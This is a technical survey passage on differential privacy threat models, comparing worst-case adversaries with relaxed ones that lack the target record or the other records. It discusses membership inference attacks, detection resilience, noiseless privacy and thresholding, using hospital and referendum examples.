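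Under add/remove adjacency, batch sizes can also reveal the target's presence. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee of DP-SGD, but Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) point out in *Counting on Dummies* that the proofs assume nobody sees how many records each batch contains. Ertan and van Dijk can reveal that number because a blank record replaces the target when it is absent, so the batch size stays the same. A hospital that trains on its own computers can keep batch sizes secret, but in federated training the server can count the messages it receives.

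Adding noise to the counts and accounting for them separately doesn't work, because the same random draw determines both the counts and the gradients. In an extreme case described by Feldman and colleagues, publishing a statistic plus noise can be private, and so can publishing the noise, but anyone with both can recover the statistic exactly. They instead add a random number of dummy records, which contribute nothing to the sum, and analyse the count and the gradients together. In their tests, this raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 24 for batches averaging 600 records.

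An implementation may add noise that differs from the noise its privacy proof assumes. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studied systems in which several servers add noise jointly, so that no single server has to be trusted. Many of these systems draw a standard noise value, round it, and then multiply it by a scale. If the scale is 2, the noise is always an even number of rounding steps. When the two possible answers are one step apart, the adversary can tell them apart by checking whether the output is odd or even. Fu and Wang distinguished neighbouring datasets with nearly 100% success in two published systems. Their attacker knew both datasets, which they regard as part of the definition of differential privacy and not as a strong assumption.

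### Why assume so much?

Differential privacy assumes a worst-case adversary mainly because nobody can list in advance what an attacker might know. *Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Netflix, which released anonymised film ratings for a competition. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the subscribers by comparing the data with ratings on IMDB, a public film website. To prevent this, Netflix would have had to anticipate every dataset that existed or might later appear. A designer who plans for the worst-case adversary doesn't need to know what information attackers have, whether they are working together, or what they are looking for.

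A mistake about any of this is also hard to correct, because the hospital can't withdraw a model that other clinics have downloaded. An assumption about what attackers don't know has to stay true as long as anyone keeps a copy.

The worst-case guarantee also gives a single ε that doesn't depend on whose data went in. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) explains that differential privacy measures how much an algorithm leaks and is not a property of the data. Once a hospital has fixed its training settings, it can state ε before collecting any records, and the same ε applies to a patient with a rare disease as to one with a common complaint. If the guarantee held only for typical data, the hospital would first have to check that its data were typical.

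Finally, guarantees against the worst-case adversary compose, which Hsu and colleagues list among the main benefits of differential privacy. If the hospital releases a new model every year from the same patients' records, each with μ = 1, an adversary who collects five of them faces a combined μ of √5, or about 2.2. At a 5% false positive rate, the adversary's power rises from 26% with one model to 72% with five. The hospital can calculate this serious loss of privacy in advance.

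The calculation works because the adversary already knows all the other records, so it can't learn anything new about them from an earlier model. An adversary that doesn't initially know those records may learn about them from last year's model, and a guarantee that relied on its ignorance may then no longer apply to this year's model.

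## How much does an adversary lose by not knowing the target record?

The worst-case adversary subtracts everyone else's contribution and then looks for the target's contribution along a direction it knows only because it holds the target record. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, worked out how well an adversary can detect the target without that record. The adversary loses fairly little of its power if the hospital releases a single number, but nearly all of it if the hospital releases millions. The result protects patients less than it seems to, because someone who wants to know whether a particular patient was in the data usually knows something about that patient.

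### The game without the target record

The game has the same two players as before.

1. The adversary builds a dataset D, chooses a training function and a noise mechanism, and gives all three to the curator.
2. The curator tosses a coin. On heads, it trains on D. On tails, it first adds a record x* that the adversary has never seen.
3. The curator sends the adversary the noisy result, which may be a whole model or a single gradient.
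4. The adversary says whether the curator added a record.

The adversary still knows every other record, the sensitivity, and the type and amount of noise. It lacks only x*.

Suppose a hospital publishes the noisy sum of its patients' changes in blood pressure after a treatment, on a scale where each patient contributes between −1 and 1. The noise has standard deviation 1, so μ = 1. The adversary knows that the other patients' changes add up to 12, and the published figure is 13.9. Subtracting leaves x = 1.9. If the adversary knows that the target's value is +1, they know that the target's presence would raise the sum. Without the record, they don't know whether the target's blood pressure rose or fell, so the target's presence could either raise or lower the sum.

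As before, x comes from N(0, σ²) if the target is absent. If the target is present, x comes from N(m, σ²) for some unknown m between −Δ and Δ. This second hypothesis is *composite* because it covers many distributions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to two known distributions, so it no longer gives the adversary a best test. The best test reports membership when x is large if m is positive, and when x is far below zero if m is negative, so no single test is best for every m. In statistical terms, no *uniformly most powerful* test exists.

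Kaissis and colleagues have the adversary run both one-sided tests at once. If the noise is symmetric, this is the same as a single test that reports membership when |x| exceeds a threshold c. The test has the most power when m is as far from zero as possible, at Δ or −Δ, so the privacy bound uses those values.

*Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens*, an earlier preprint by the same group, derives this test differently, by replacing the unknown m with the value that best fits the data. With one observation, that value is x itself, so the likelihood ratio becomes exp(x²/2σ²), which increases with |x|.

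### What the sign is worth

A false alarm can now come from either tail of the noise, so the adversary has to split its false positive rate between them. Let z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2). The threshold is c = σz, and the power is

1 − β = Φ(μ − z) + Φ(−μ − z).

The first term is the chance that x passes the threshold on the correct side, and the second is the chance that it passes the one on the wrong side. At μ = 1 and α = 5%, z is 1.96 and the power is 16.9% + 0.2%, or about 17%. An adversary who knows the sign needs x to exceed only 1.64, and has a power of 26%. In the blood pressure example, x = 1.9 falls between the two thresholds, so only the adversary with the record reports membership.

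The table gives the power at a 5% false positive rate. The last column is for the case, discussed later, in which the hospital releases 100 numbers instead of one.

| Effect size μ | Knows the target record | Doesn't know it, one number released | Doesn't know it, 100 numbers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 26% | 17% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 16% |

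In one dimension, an adversary that doesn't know the target record loses a third of its power at μ = 1 but hardly any at μ = 3. The pattern is similar at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where not knowing the record reduces power from 1.8% to 1.1% at μ = 1 and from 46% to 39% at μ = 3.

When the record is a single number, not knowing its sign can lower ε by at most ln 2, or about 0.7, so an ε of 8 could fall to 7.3 at best. The adversary can run the worst-case test once for each sign and report membership if either test is positive. Its power is then at least as high as if it knew the sign, and its false positive rate at most doubles. A factor of two in the false positive rate corresponds to a difference of ln 2 in ε. At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, ε is 3.8 for the worst-case adversary and 3.1 for the adversary that doesn't know the sign.

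The preprint's headline example, quoted earlier, looks better than this, with ε falling from 0.95 to 0.37 at μ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁴, but both ε values are too low. The standard conversion from μ to ε, which *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* also uses, gives about 1.7 for the worst-case adversary and about 1.0 for the two-sided test. The published values would be roughly right for a δ near 0.01. The relaxation therefore lowers ε by about 40% in this example, not the 60% implied by the published values.

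Even this modest gain disappears if the adversary can work out the sign without the record. For example, a patient can only raise a count of people with HIV, so the adversary can use the one-sided test, which requires knowing the direction of the record's effect but not its size. If the patient has HIV, this test detects them 26% of the time at μ = 1. The adversary in the game chooses the function, so it could choose a count. The 17% limit therefore holds only for functions that a record can push either way, a condition that the theorem leaves out.

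A good guess at the sign also helps. If the adversary guesses that the target's blood pressure rose and uses the one-sided test, the test's power is 26% when the guess is right and 0.4% when it is wrong. The one-sided test has higher average power than the two-sided test once the adversary is about 65% sure of the sign.

### Releasing many numbers

A trained model consists of many numbers, and the target record can shift them in any direction. An adversary who doesn't know the direction can still measure how far the whole output is from where it would be without the target. If the hospital releases d numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the adversary can subtract f(D), square the differences, add up the squares and divide by σ² to get a statistic S.

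If the target is absent, S is the sum of d squared standard normal draws, so it follows the *chi-squared distribution* with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. If the target is present and shifts the output by the full Δ, S follows the *noncentral chi-squared distribution* with d degrees of freedom and *noncentrality* κ = μ², which has mean d + κ and variance 2d + 4κ. The distribution of S does not depend on the direction of the shift.

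At d = 100 and μ = 1, S averages 100 without the target and 101 with it, and the noise gives S a standard deviation of about 14. The adversary reports membership when S exceeds 124.3, which gives a 5% false positive rate and a power of 5.8%. At d = 10 the power is 8.2%. The worst-case adversary knows the direction, so its power is 26% for any d.

Kaissis and colleagues call this effect the "blessing of dimensionality". It can lower ε far more than not knowing the sign does. At μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, increasing the dimension from 1 to 30 lowers the relaxed adversary's ε from 3.1 to 0.46.

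For large d, both distributions of S are close to normal. If κ is also small compared with d, they have nearly the same spread, √(2d), and their means differ by κ. The adversary's task is then almost the same as the original game, but with an effect size of

κ/√(2d).

Suppose the hospital makes N releases with the same noise, and the target pushes each of them in the same way. The adversary can average them, which divides the noise by √N. The effect size for someone who knows the direction becomes √N·μ, so κ = Nμ², and the effect size for someone who doesn't is

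Nμ²/√(2d).

The formula published in 2023 differs from this one because it places μ² under the square root, which gives Nμ/√(2d). A longer version printed beside it has 2d in a denominator where 2√d belongs. In Kaissis and colleagues' own example, μ = 0.2, d = 300 and N = 150, so κ is 6 and the effect size is 0.24. The exact power at a 5% false positive rate is about 8%, which matches the formula above, while the two printed versions give 34% and 5.5%. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with the correct formula, and the shorter version in the preprint is also correct. The worst-case adversary's power in this example is 79%.

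The 2023 paper also has a formula for two releases with different amounts of noise, but it can badly understate the risk. It averages the releases with equal weight, which is the best choice only when their noise is equal. For example, if Δ = 1 and the releases have σ = 1 and σ = 10, the formula gives κ = 0.04, although the first release alone has κ = 1. An adversary who gives more weight to the more precise release gets κ = 1.01. Someone who changes the noise level during training shouldn't use this formula.

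The assumption that the target's gradient always points in the same direction favours the adversary. In real training, the gradient changes direction as the model changes. If the gradient at each step were at right angles to all the earlier ones, the adversary's effect size would be smaller by a factor of √N.

Statisticians had studied the same detection problem before it came up in privacy research. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) cites a 2003 result by Ingster and Suslina that a test can reliably detect a signal of unknown direction only when the signal's length is at least on the order of d^(1/4)·σ. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) reaches the same scale with a chi-squared test. The formula above also gives this scale, since Nμ²/√(2d) reaches 1 when the combined effect size √N·μ reaches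 (2d)^(1/4).

For a model with 1.5 million parameters, that threshold is about 42, so an adversary who doesn't know the direction needs a combined effect size of about 42 to do as well as the worst-case adversary does at 1. At a combined effect size of 1, the adversary who doesn't know the direction has a power of 5.006% at a 5% false positive rate, barely above the 5% it would get by guessing.

This figure applies only to an adversary who considers every direction equally likely, for whom the size of the output is the best statistic. An adversary who designs the dataset can do better. Kaissis and colleagues point out that such an adversary could make the target affect only one coordinate, so they use d = 1 as the worst case in most of their analysis.

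### Laplace noise, random batches and λ-detection resilience

Some mechanisms add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. With Laplace noise, an adversary who knows the target's value can reach a power of e^μ·α at a low false positive rate α, where μ is now the sensitivity divided by the scale of the noise. An adversary who doesn't know the value's sign reaches cosh(μ)·α, where cosh(μ) is the average of e^μ and e^−μ. At μ = 1 and α = 5%, the power is 7.7% instead of 13.6%. As μ grows, the ratio of the relaxed adversary's power to the worst-case adversary's falls towards one half at low false positive rates.

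Random batches weaken both adversaries. If a record enters the batch with probability q, each adversary's power is q times its power without sampling plus (1 − q) times α. With q = 0.1, μ = 1 and α = 5%, the worst-case adversary's power falls from 26% to 7.1% and the relaxed adversary's from 17% to 6.2%. Kaissis and colleagues combine many such training steps numerically.

Kaissis and colleagues express all these results as a new guarantee, *λ-detection resilience*. A mechanism satisfies it if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every false positive rate α, an adversary who doesn't know the target record has a miss rate of at least λ(α). Like the worst-case adversary's trade-off function, λ is a curve. The two-sided test gives a different curve depending on whether the adversary initially presumes the target absent or present. Kaissis and colleagues merge the two into one symmetric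 curve that favours the adversary at least as much as either.

Any mechanism that satisfies differential privacy with trade-off function f also satisfies detection resilience with a curve at least as high as f, but the converse is false. A hospital could release 100 numbers with μ = 1 and truthfully report that an adversary who does not know the target record has a power of 5.8% at a 5% false positive rate. Anyone who obtains the record can then measure those numbers along its direction and raise the power to 26%. Differential privacy still limits the power to that value, so the guarantee can weaken only to the worst-case one. Detection resilience also fails to compose when later releases depend on earlier ones. Kaissis and colleagues nevertheless used it to justify training with less noise, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67% to 81%.

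### Does the game describe a hospital's attacker?

Kaissis and colleagues introduce the game with the example of a hospital that trains a model on records it never releases and then shares the model. An outsider attacking the model lacks the training set and has to use other data from the same population. In the game, however, the adversary builds the training set itself and lacks only one record.

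The preprint has the same problem. Its adversary has no access to either dataset, yet supposedly knows everything except the direction in which the target's record moves the result. Without the dataset, the adversary can't calculate f(D) to subtract it from the published result. Someone who doesn't know that the other patients' changes add up to 12 can learn very little about one patient from the published 13.9.

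Real attackers usually have the target record. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), for example, the attacker has the record, can draw on data from the same population, and can copy the training method. It can query the model but doesn't have the model's parameters or the training set.

| | Worst-case adversary | Adversary in the game | Typical membership attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
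| Target record | Known | Unknown | Known |
| Other records | Known | Known | Unknown |

The typical attacker is neither stronger nor weaker than the adversary in the game, so a bound on one doesn't apply to the other. Suppose that one of the numbers a hospital releases depends only on patients with a very rare mutation. An outsider can be almost certain, without seeing the other records, that they contribute nothing to that number. If the outsider also knows that the target has the mutation, and the target moves the number by the full sensitivity, the outsider's power at μ = 1 is close to the worst-case 26%. The bound for an adversary without the target record would limit that power to 17%, or less if the hospital released many numbers.

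The game better fits someone who has the whole dataset and wants to know whether the model was also trained on anything else. For example, a clinic might supply the notes for training a model and suspect the hospital of adding some of its own.

Attackers who know part of the target record, like the clerk with the appointment reminder, fall between these cases. If such an attacker also had the other records, this partial knowledge could undo most of the protection that comes from not knowing the full record. Suppose the attacker can narrow the target record down to 10 possibilities, say one for each likely diagnosis. It can run the worst-case test for each one at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which keeps the total false positive rate at 5% or less. At μ = 3, its power is at least 66%, provided that every candidate would push the output by the full Δ. At a 5% false positive rate, an attacker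 who measures only the size of a 100-number output has a power of 16%, and one who knows the record has 91%.

A rough idea of the direction is useful too. If the attacker's guess has a cosine similarity of ρ with the true direction (1 for a perfect guess, 0 for one at right angles), measuring the output along the guess gives an effect size of ρμ. When μ = 1 and the output has 100 numbers, this beats measuring the size of the output if ρ exceeds 0.07. With 1.5 million numbers, ρ only needs to exceed 0.0006. A patient's diagnosis alone can provide a guess this good, because training a standard classifier on an example labelled "diabetic" always pushes up the parameter that sets the model's baseline tendency to answer "diabetic".

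The preprint suggests that a hospital could state the probability that an attacker lacks the dataset, and use the relaxed bound with that probability and the worst-case bound otherwise. A hospital has no obvious way to measure that probability. It would also need the probability that the attacker lacks the target record instead, because the relaxed bound depends on that.

### Offline attacks

Kaissis and colleagues justify their game partly by comparing it to *offline* membership attacks, and describe the two adversaries' capabilities as identical. Offline attacks come from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which formulates membership inference as a game in which the attacker receives the target record and its correct label.

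In LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' full attack, the attacker trains many imitation models on data from the same population, half of them with the target record and half without it. The attacker records each model's confidence p in the target's correct label, rescales it to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normally distributed, and fits one normal curve to each half. The attacker then queries the real model on the target and calculates which curve better explains the model's rescaled confidence.

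The full attack takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train new models after learning which record is the target. The offline version trains all its imitation models in advance, without the target. The attacker then queries the real model on the target and reports membership if the model is much more confident than the imitation models were.

Neither this attacker nor the adversary in Kaissis and colleagues' game knows what the model would look like if the target had been in the training data. But the offline attacker has the target record, so it knows to measure the model's confidence in that record, which tends to rise if the model trains on it. It therefore uses a one-sided test, and the only thing it doesn't know is how large the increase would be.

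In practice, the two normal curves have different spreads, and the offline attack loses some power. If the spreads were equal, it would lose nothing, because a one-sided test that reports membership above a threshold is the best possible test for a positive shift of any size. The table shows the offline attack's success at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training data | Full attack | Offline attack |
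|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| WikiText-103 text | 1.4% | 1.2% |

These losses of 14% to 19% come from not training on the target. They don't measure what an attacker loses by not having the target record, because such an attacker couldn't query the model on it.

Later attacks also use the target record. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) compares the target with many random records from the population and counts how often the evidence favours the target. Its offline version uses only imitation models trained without the target, but it still calculates their predictions for the target. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes offline LiRA as a version that needs less computation and omits the curve for models trained with the target. In all of these attacks, "offline" refers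 to when the attacker trains its models, not to whether the attacker has the record.

### What the audits tested

Kaissis and colleagues checked their bounds by attacking small models. They generated 1,025 examples with one feature each, in two classes, and held one back as the target, flipping its label to give it a large effect. They then audited a single training step of a one-unit linear model at μ = 1 and averaged the results over 1,024 runs.

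The first experiment used Carlini and colleagues' offline attack, which relies on the model's confidence. The attacker's error rates came very close to the bound for an adversary without the target record. But this attack scores the model on the target record, so the attacker had the record that the game withholds. An attacker with the record can use a one-sided test, which the two-sided bound doesn't limit. The close match is therefore not evidence that other attackers with the record would do as badly.

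In the second attack, Kaissis and colleagues used the gradients from the last training step as the known dataset. They planted a canary gradient of length Δ that was zero in all but one coordinate, added noise, and used the size of the result to decide whether the canary was present. The error rates matched the bound exactly. Because the experiment used the same noise, shift and test as the theorem, it confirms the calculation but can't show whether a different test would do better.

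*Tight Auditing* uses the same kind of canary with a more powerful test. Its auditor takes the dot product of the noisy gradient and the canary, which measures the output along the canary's direction. This turns the problem back into the worst-case game, with a power of 26% at μ = 1.

In their third experiment, Kaissis and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training a linear network with a 50-dimensional hidden layer on data from 442 diabetes patients and repeating the gradient attack at μ = 2. The attack was much weaker than in one dimension, as the theory predicts. At a 5% false positive rate, the chi-squared formula gives a power of 11% in 50 dimensions, compared with 52% in one.

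The preprint's experiments were simulations that used random draws instead of a trained model. In one, the adversary received 50 noisy releases of 50 numbers each and couldn't reduce the dimension. At δ = 0.01, ε was about 6 for the worst-case adversary, 5.4 for an adversary who lacked only the sign of a single number, and 0.76 for one who had to search all 50 dimensions. The error rates again matched the theory.

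In the diabetes experiment, the auditors planted the canary themselves and knew which coordinate it was in. Testing only that coordinate, with the correct sign, would have given a theoretical power of 64%, the same as for a single number. The power dropped to 11% only because the test ignored the direction, and an attacker who holds the patient's record has no reason to use that test.

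## How much does an adversary lose by not knowing the other records?

An adversary who holds a patient's record usually doesn't have everyone else's. It knows the direction in which that record would shift the output, but it can't subtract the other patients' contributions, which hide the target just as added noise does. The adversary's effect size can fall from 1 to 0.10 if it knows none of 10,000 other patients' records, but only to 0.71 if it knows 99% of them.

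### Unknown records act as noise

Suppose the hospital publishes another noisy sum of blood pressure changes, with Δ = 1 and σ = 1. The target's change is +1. The sum also covers 10,000 other patients, whose changes have a variance of 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). The adversary knows the target's record, the distribution of changes among patients, and some of the other patients' exact changes.

1. The adversary subtracts every change it knows.
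2. For each of the U patients it doesn't know, it subtracts the average change.
3. This leaves the hospital's noise, the U patients' deviations from the average, and the target's contribution if the target is in the data.

If the patients' changes are independent, their variances add up. With a variance of v per unknown record, the total variance is σ² + Uv. A sum of many small independent deviations is roughly normal, so the adversary is back in the worst-case game, but with more noise:

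μ = Δ/√(σ² + Uv).

The last column of the table gives the noise that the hospital would need to keep μ at 0.1.

| Other records known | Unknown records | Effect size μ | Power at α = 5% | σ needed for μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.10 | 6.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.30 | 9.0% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.71 | 17% | 9.95 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.95 | 24% | 9.995 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 26% | 10 |

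The hospital could publish the exact sum if the adversary knew no other records, but it would need almost as much noise against an adversary who knew 90% of them as against the worst-case adversary.

How much the adversary loses depends on the number of unknown records, not their share of the dataset. In a dataset of 10 million patients, an adversary who knew 99% of the records would still not know 100,000 of them, and μ would be only 0.03.

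The formula assumes that the other patients' changes are independent of one another and of the target's, that the adversary knows their distribution, and that the unknown total is roughly normal. It also assumes that the hospital publishes only one sum, because a second sum over the same patients without the target would let the adversary cancel out the unknown records. The target's change in this example is ten times the typical size. A patient with a typical change of 0.1 has μ ≈ 0.01 if the adversary knows no other records.

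### Privacy without added noise

In 2011, Bhaskar and colleagues turned this idea into a definition called *noiseless privacy*. A probability distribution generates both the dataset D and the adversary's partial knowledge B. A mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for any target, any two values a and b that the target's record could have, any partial knowledge B compatible with both, and any set S of outputs,

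Pr[M(D) ∈ S | target = a, B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | target = b, B] + δ.

This condition resembles replace-one differential privacy, but its probabilities also include the randomness of the unknown records, so a mechanism that adds no noise can satisfy it.

In *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019) explain a flaw in noiseless privacy. Suppose every patient in a trial received the same treatment, which either raises or lowers blood pressure, and the adversary doesn't know which. The published average reveals the treatment's effect, and so the likely change in the target's blood pressure. This counts as a serious leak under noiseless privacy, although the target's own record barely affected the average. An adversary who already knew the effect would learn almost nothing, so under this definition the less informed adversary is the greater threat.

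*Distributional differential privacy*, which Bassily and colleagues proposed in 2013, avoids this problem by defining a mechanism as private if a simulator can produce nearly the same output without the target's record. In the trial, the simulator can do this because the other patients' records also reveal the effect of the treatment. But if every record in a database has a duplicate, the simulator can restore the missing record from its duplicate, so a mechanism that publishes the entire database satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

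Desfontaines and colleagues respond by restricting such definitions to cases where the adversary's knowledge is independent of the fact that the mechanism protects. They prove that, under this condition, an adversary who knows more is never weaker. If two patients' diagnoses are linked, the hospital has to protect both together, or protect only what one diagnosis reveals beyond the other.

A hospital can also combine the randomness in its data with added noise. *Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) derives explicit privacy parameters for the case of Laplace noise. *Statistical Privacy* does so for counts and compares added noise with answering from a random sample of the records. For the same loss of accuracy, the privacy from sampling compares favourably with that from added noise.

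The combination helps least with rare conditions. If each of 10,000 patients has a 0.01% chance of having a disease, the count has a variance of only about 1, so the unknown patients hide the target about as well as noise with σ = 1 would. *Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) objects more broadly that noiseless methods require records to be independent draws from one known distribution.

### Passive and active adversaries

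Desfontaines and colleagues distinguish two adversaries with partial knowledge. A *passive* adversary learns some of the records but can't influence them, like someone who knows a few participants in a clinical study. An *active* adversary can also choose some of the records, for example by creating fake accounts on a service that publishes usage statistics.

An active adversary can pick the most useful value of B, so the guarantee against it must hold for every possible value. The guarantee against a passive adversary averages over the values B is likely to take, so δ also covers the chance that the adversary happens to know something unusually revealing. If δ = 0, the two guarantees are equivalent.

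For counts, sums and averages, an adversary who chooses the values of a fixed set of records is also no stronger than one who only knows them, provided the records are independent. Either adversary can subtract the contribution of those records, whatever their values are.

Desfontaines and colleagues' main example is a referendum with more than 10 million voters, in which the government publishes the exact result. Differential privacy gives no guarantee here, because someone who knew every other vote could work out the last one. But it is reasonable to assume that nobody knows more than 99% of the votes, which leaves at least 100,000 unknown.

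Suppose that each unknown voter has between a 10% and a 90% chance of voting Yes. One can describe such a vote as a two-stage process: with probability 20% the voter tosses a fair coin, and otherwise votes according to some other probability. About 20,000 of the unknown votes are then coin tosses, which hide the target's vote. For n unknown votes, each with a chance of Yes between λ and 1 − λ, the theorem gives

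ε = √(14 ln(1/δ) / (λ(n − 1))),

provided that the result is at most 1 and at least 27/(λ(n − 1)). With n = 100,000, λ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, ε is about 0.16. This is a cautious figure, since Desfontaines and colleagues report that a numerical version of the bound is far tighter. The formula for μ, with a variance of at least 0.09 per vote, gives an effect size of about 0.01.

The theorem improves on earlier results mainly in δ. When voters have different chances of voting Yes, δ shrank only in proportion to 1/√n in earlier bounds. For 100,000 unknown votes, δ would be on the order of 0.003, which is far too large to be useful.

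The referendum theorem requires votes that are hard to predict. When almost everyone gives the same answer, a common safeguard is *thresholding*, publishing a count only if it exceeds some number T. Suppose each of 1,000 people has less than a 0.5% chance of answering Yes, so at most about five Yes answers are expected, and T = 20. The count will almost certainly stay below the threshold, and an adversary who knows none of the answers learns next to nothing. Desfontaines and colleagues' formula gives ε and δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ each.

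Thresholding can fail completely against an active adversary. Suppose that 1,000 people vote, almost nobody votes Yes, and the organisers publish the count only if it exceeds 100. An adversary who controls 100 voters makes all of them vote Yes. The organisers then publish a count of 101 if the target votes Yes, and withhold a count of 100 if the target votes No. Desfontaines's post on the blog *Ted is writing things* mentions that researchers defeated a threshold in Facebook's ad-targeting system in a similar way. An active adversary who controls only 15 voters has a milder effect, in effect lowering the threshold by 15.

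Together, these two results partly justify *k-anonymity*, an older approach that publishes a group only if it has at least k members. Large groups are safe because the adversary is unsure who belongs to them, and small groups are never published. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of belonging to each group have a particular shape, and that the publisher always keeps the size of one special group secret. In the blog post, Desfontaines calls these assumptions weird.

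### Membership inference privacy for trained models

In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derive the best strategy for an attacker who is unsure of the other training records. The attacker works out what a worst-case adversary would conclude for each possible set of other records, then averages those conclusions, weighting each by how plausible its set is.

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) uses a standard membership game to define a guarantee against an attacker who knows none of the other records.

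1. The hospital draws n patients at random from a population and trains a model on their records.
2. It tosses a coin, then picks either a random patient from the training data or a new patient from the same population.
3. The attacker receives that patient's record and the model, and guesses whether the patient was in the training data. It knows the population's distribution but none of the training records.

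Some patients are easier to detect than others, so the attacker can accept different false positive rates for different patients, as long as the overall rate is α. A training method satisfies *f-membership inference privacy* (f-MIP) if no such attacker can have a miss rate below f(α). Any method that is differentially private with trade-off function f satisfies f-MIP, but the converse is false.

The attacker can't plant records, and the target is a typical member of the population. Both assumptions make the threat model weaker than that of differential privacy, and the second can leave unusual patients exposed. If a model fully exposes one patient in 10,000, the attacker's average power rises by at most 0.01 percentage points.

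Leemann and colleagues prove that ordinary training without any added noise can satisfy f-MIP. Consider one training step that releases the average of n gradients, each a list of d numbers. The attacker calculates the target's gradient and measures how far it is from the released average, relative to how much gradients normally vary. If the target was in the batch, the average should be slightly closer to its gradient. For large n and d, the attacker's best trade-off approaches the Gaussian one. For a gradient of typical length, their formula simplifies to

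μ ≈ √(d/n).

The calculation for the blood pressure sum gives the same answer. A typical gradient has length √d, measured in standard deviations, and the other gradients in the batch add noise of about √n in any direction.

More parameters therefore make the attack easier, because this attacker has the target's gradient and can use all d coordinates as evidence. Extra parameters help protect only against an adversary who lacks the target record. If a hospital retrains only a model's last layer, which has 650 parameters, batches of 2,600 records give μ ≈ 0.5 per step. A full model with 1.5 million parameters would need batches of 6 million for the same μ.

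Leemann and colleagues then estimated μ for whole training runs. For an image classifier with 650 trainable parameters, they found that any target of μ > 0.86 required no added noise. They also tested the theory by running attacks. The attacker's error rates matched the prediction on simulated gradients, whose distribution it knew. On gradients from real models, it had to estimate the distribution and did worse than predicted. It also gained little from seeing five steps instead of one, probably because successive updates are similar, whereas the theory assumes they are independent.

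The theory and these attacks apply to typical gradients. For large n, μ is about ten times larger for a gradient that is ten times longer than usual, relative to normal variation.

Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, use a version of the guarantee that has to hold for every target instead of on average. They studied a way of sharing school records in which outside researchers receive synthetic data and can then ask the school to run their code on the real data without noise. They used membership attacks to measure leakage from this second stage, which differential privacy can't cover, and found it moderate. They point out that no mechanism can enforce the guarantee, so one can only measure it.

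### Practical membership privacy

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker that knows more about the other records than the attacker in Leemann and colleagues' game. This attacker has a *parent set* X of 2n records and knows that the hospital trained on a random half of them, but not which half. For example, it might have the records of all 20,000 people registered at a group of practices and know that the hospital used 10,000 of them.

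A training algorithm A satisfies *practical membership privacy* (PMP) with respect to X if, for every record x in X and every set S of outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with x ∈ D and x ∉ D swapped. The probabilities cover both the algorithm's randomness and the random choice of D. When δ = 0, an attacker can be right about any record at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time. This is the worst-case formula with the PMP value of ε. Unlike f-MIP, the guarantee covers every record in X, including unusual ones.

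Knowing the parent set helps the attacker only modestly. In the blood pressure example, the sum has a variance of about 50 when the attacker knows the parent set of 20,000 patients, from which 10,000 were chosen at random, compared with 100 when the attacker knows only the distribution. This raises the effect size from 0.10 to 0.14.

Lowy and colleagues' best-known figure is for the *exponential mechanism*, which chooses one option from a list and favours those that fit the data well. They state that a mechanism with ε = 7.5 can satisfy PMP with ε = 0.1, which would lower the limit on the attacker's success from 99.9% to 52.5%.

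This 75-fold drop holds only for certain parent sets. The closest reported experiment had n = 6, because the computation grows exponentially with n. Two of the 12 records in the parent set were extreme outliers, made by multiplying ordinary records by 100 and then shortening any record longer than 50. The mechanism chose among 32 vectors of length 1, favouring those closest on average to the data. With a stated ε of 10, the PMP value was 0.123.

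Most of this drop comes from a loose sensitivity bound, not from the attacker's ignorance. Adding an outlier increases the distance to every option by nearly the same amount, about 50. The sensitivity includes this common shift, but the shift cancels out when the mechanism compares the options. The choice depends on the differences between the options' distances, and one record can change each difference by at most 4. Redoing the privacy calculation with that number gives an ε of at most about 0.4, even for an adversary who knows every other record. Not knowing the other records can therefore account only for the fall from about 0.4 to 0.123.

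An experiment with more ordinary data showed a smaller drop. Its ε was 28.5 for arbitrary data and 5 when all the data had to come from the parent set. It fell to 2.14 when the attacker also didn't know which records the hospital had used, though an attacker could still be right up to 89% of the time. Restricting the data lowered ε by a factor of almost six, and hiding which records were used lowered it by a further factor of just over two.

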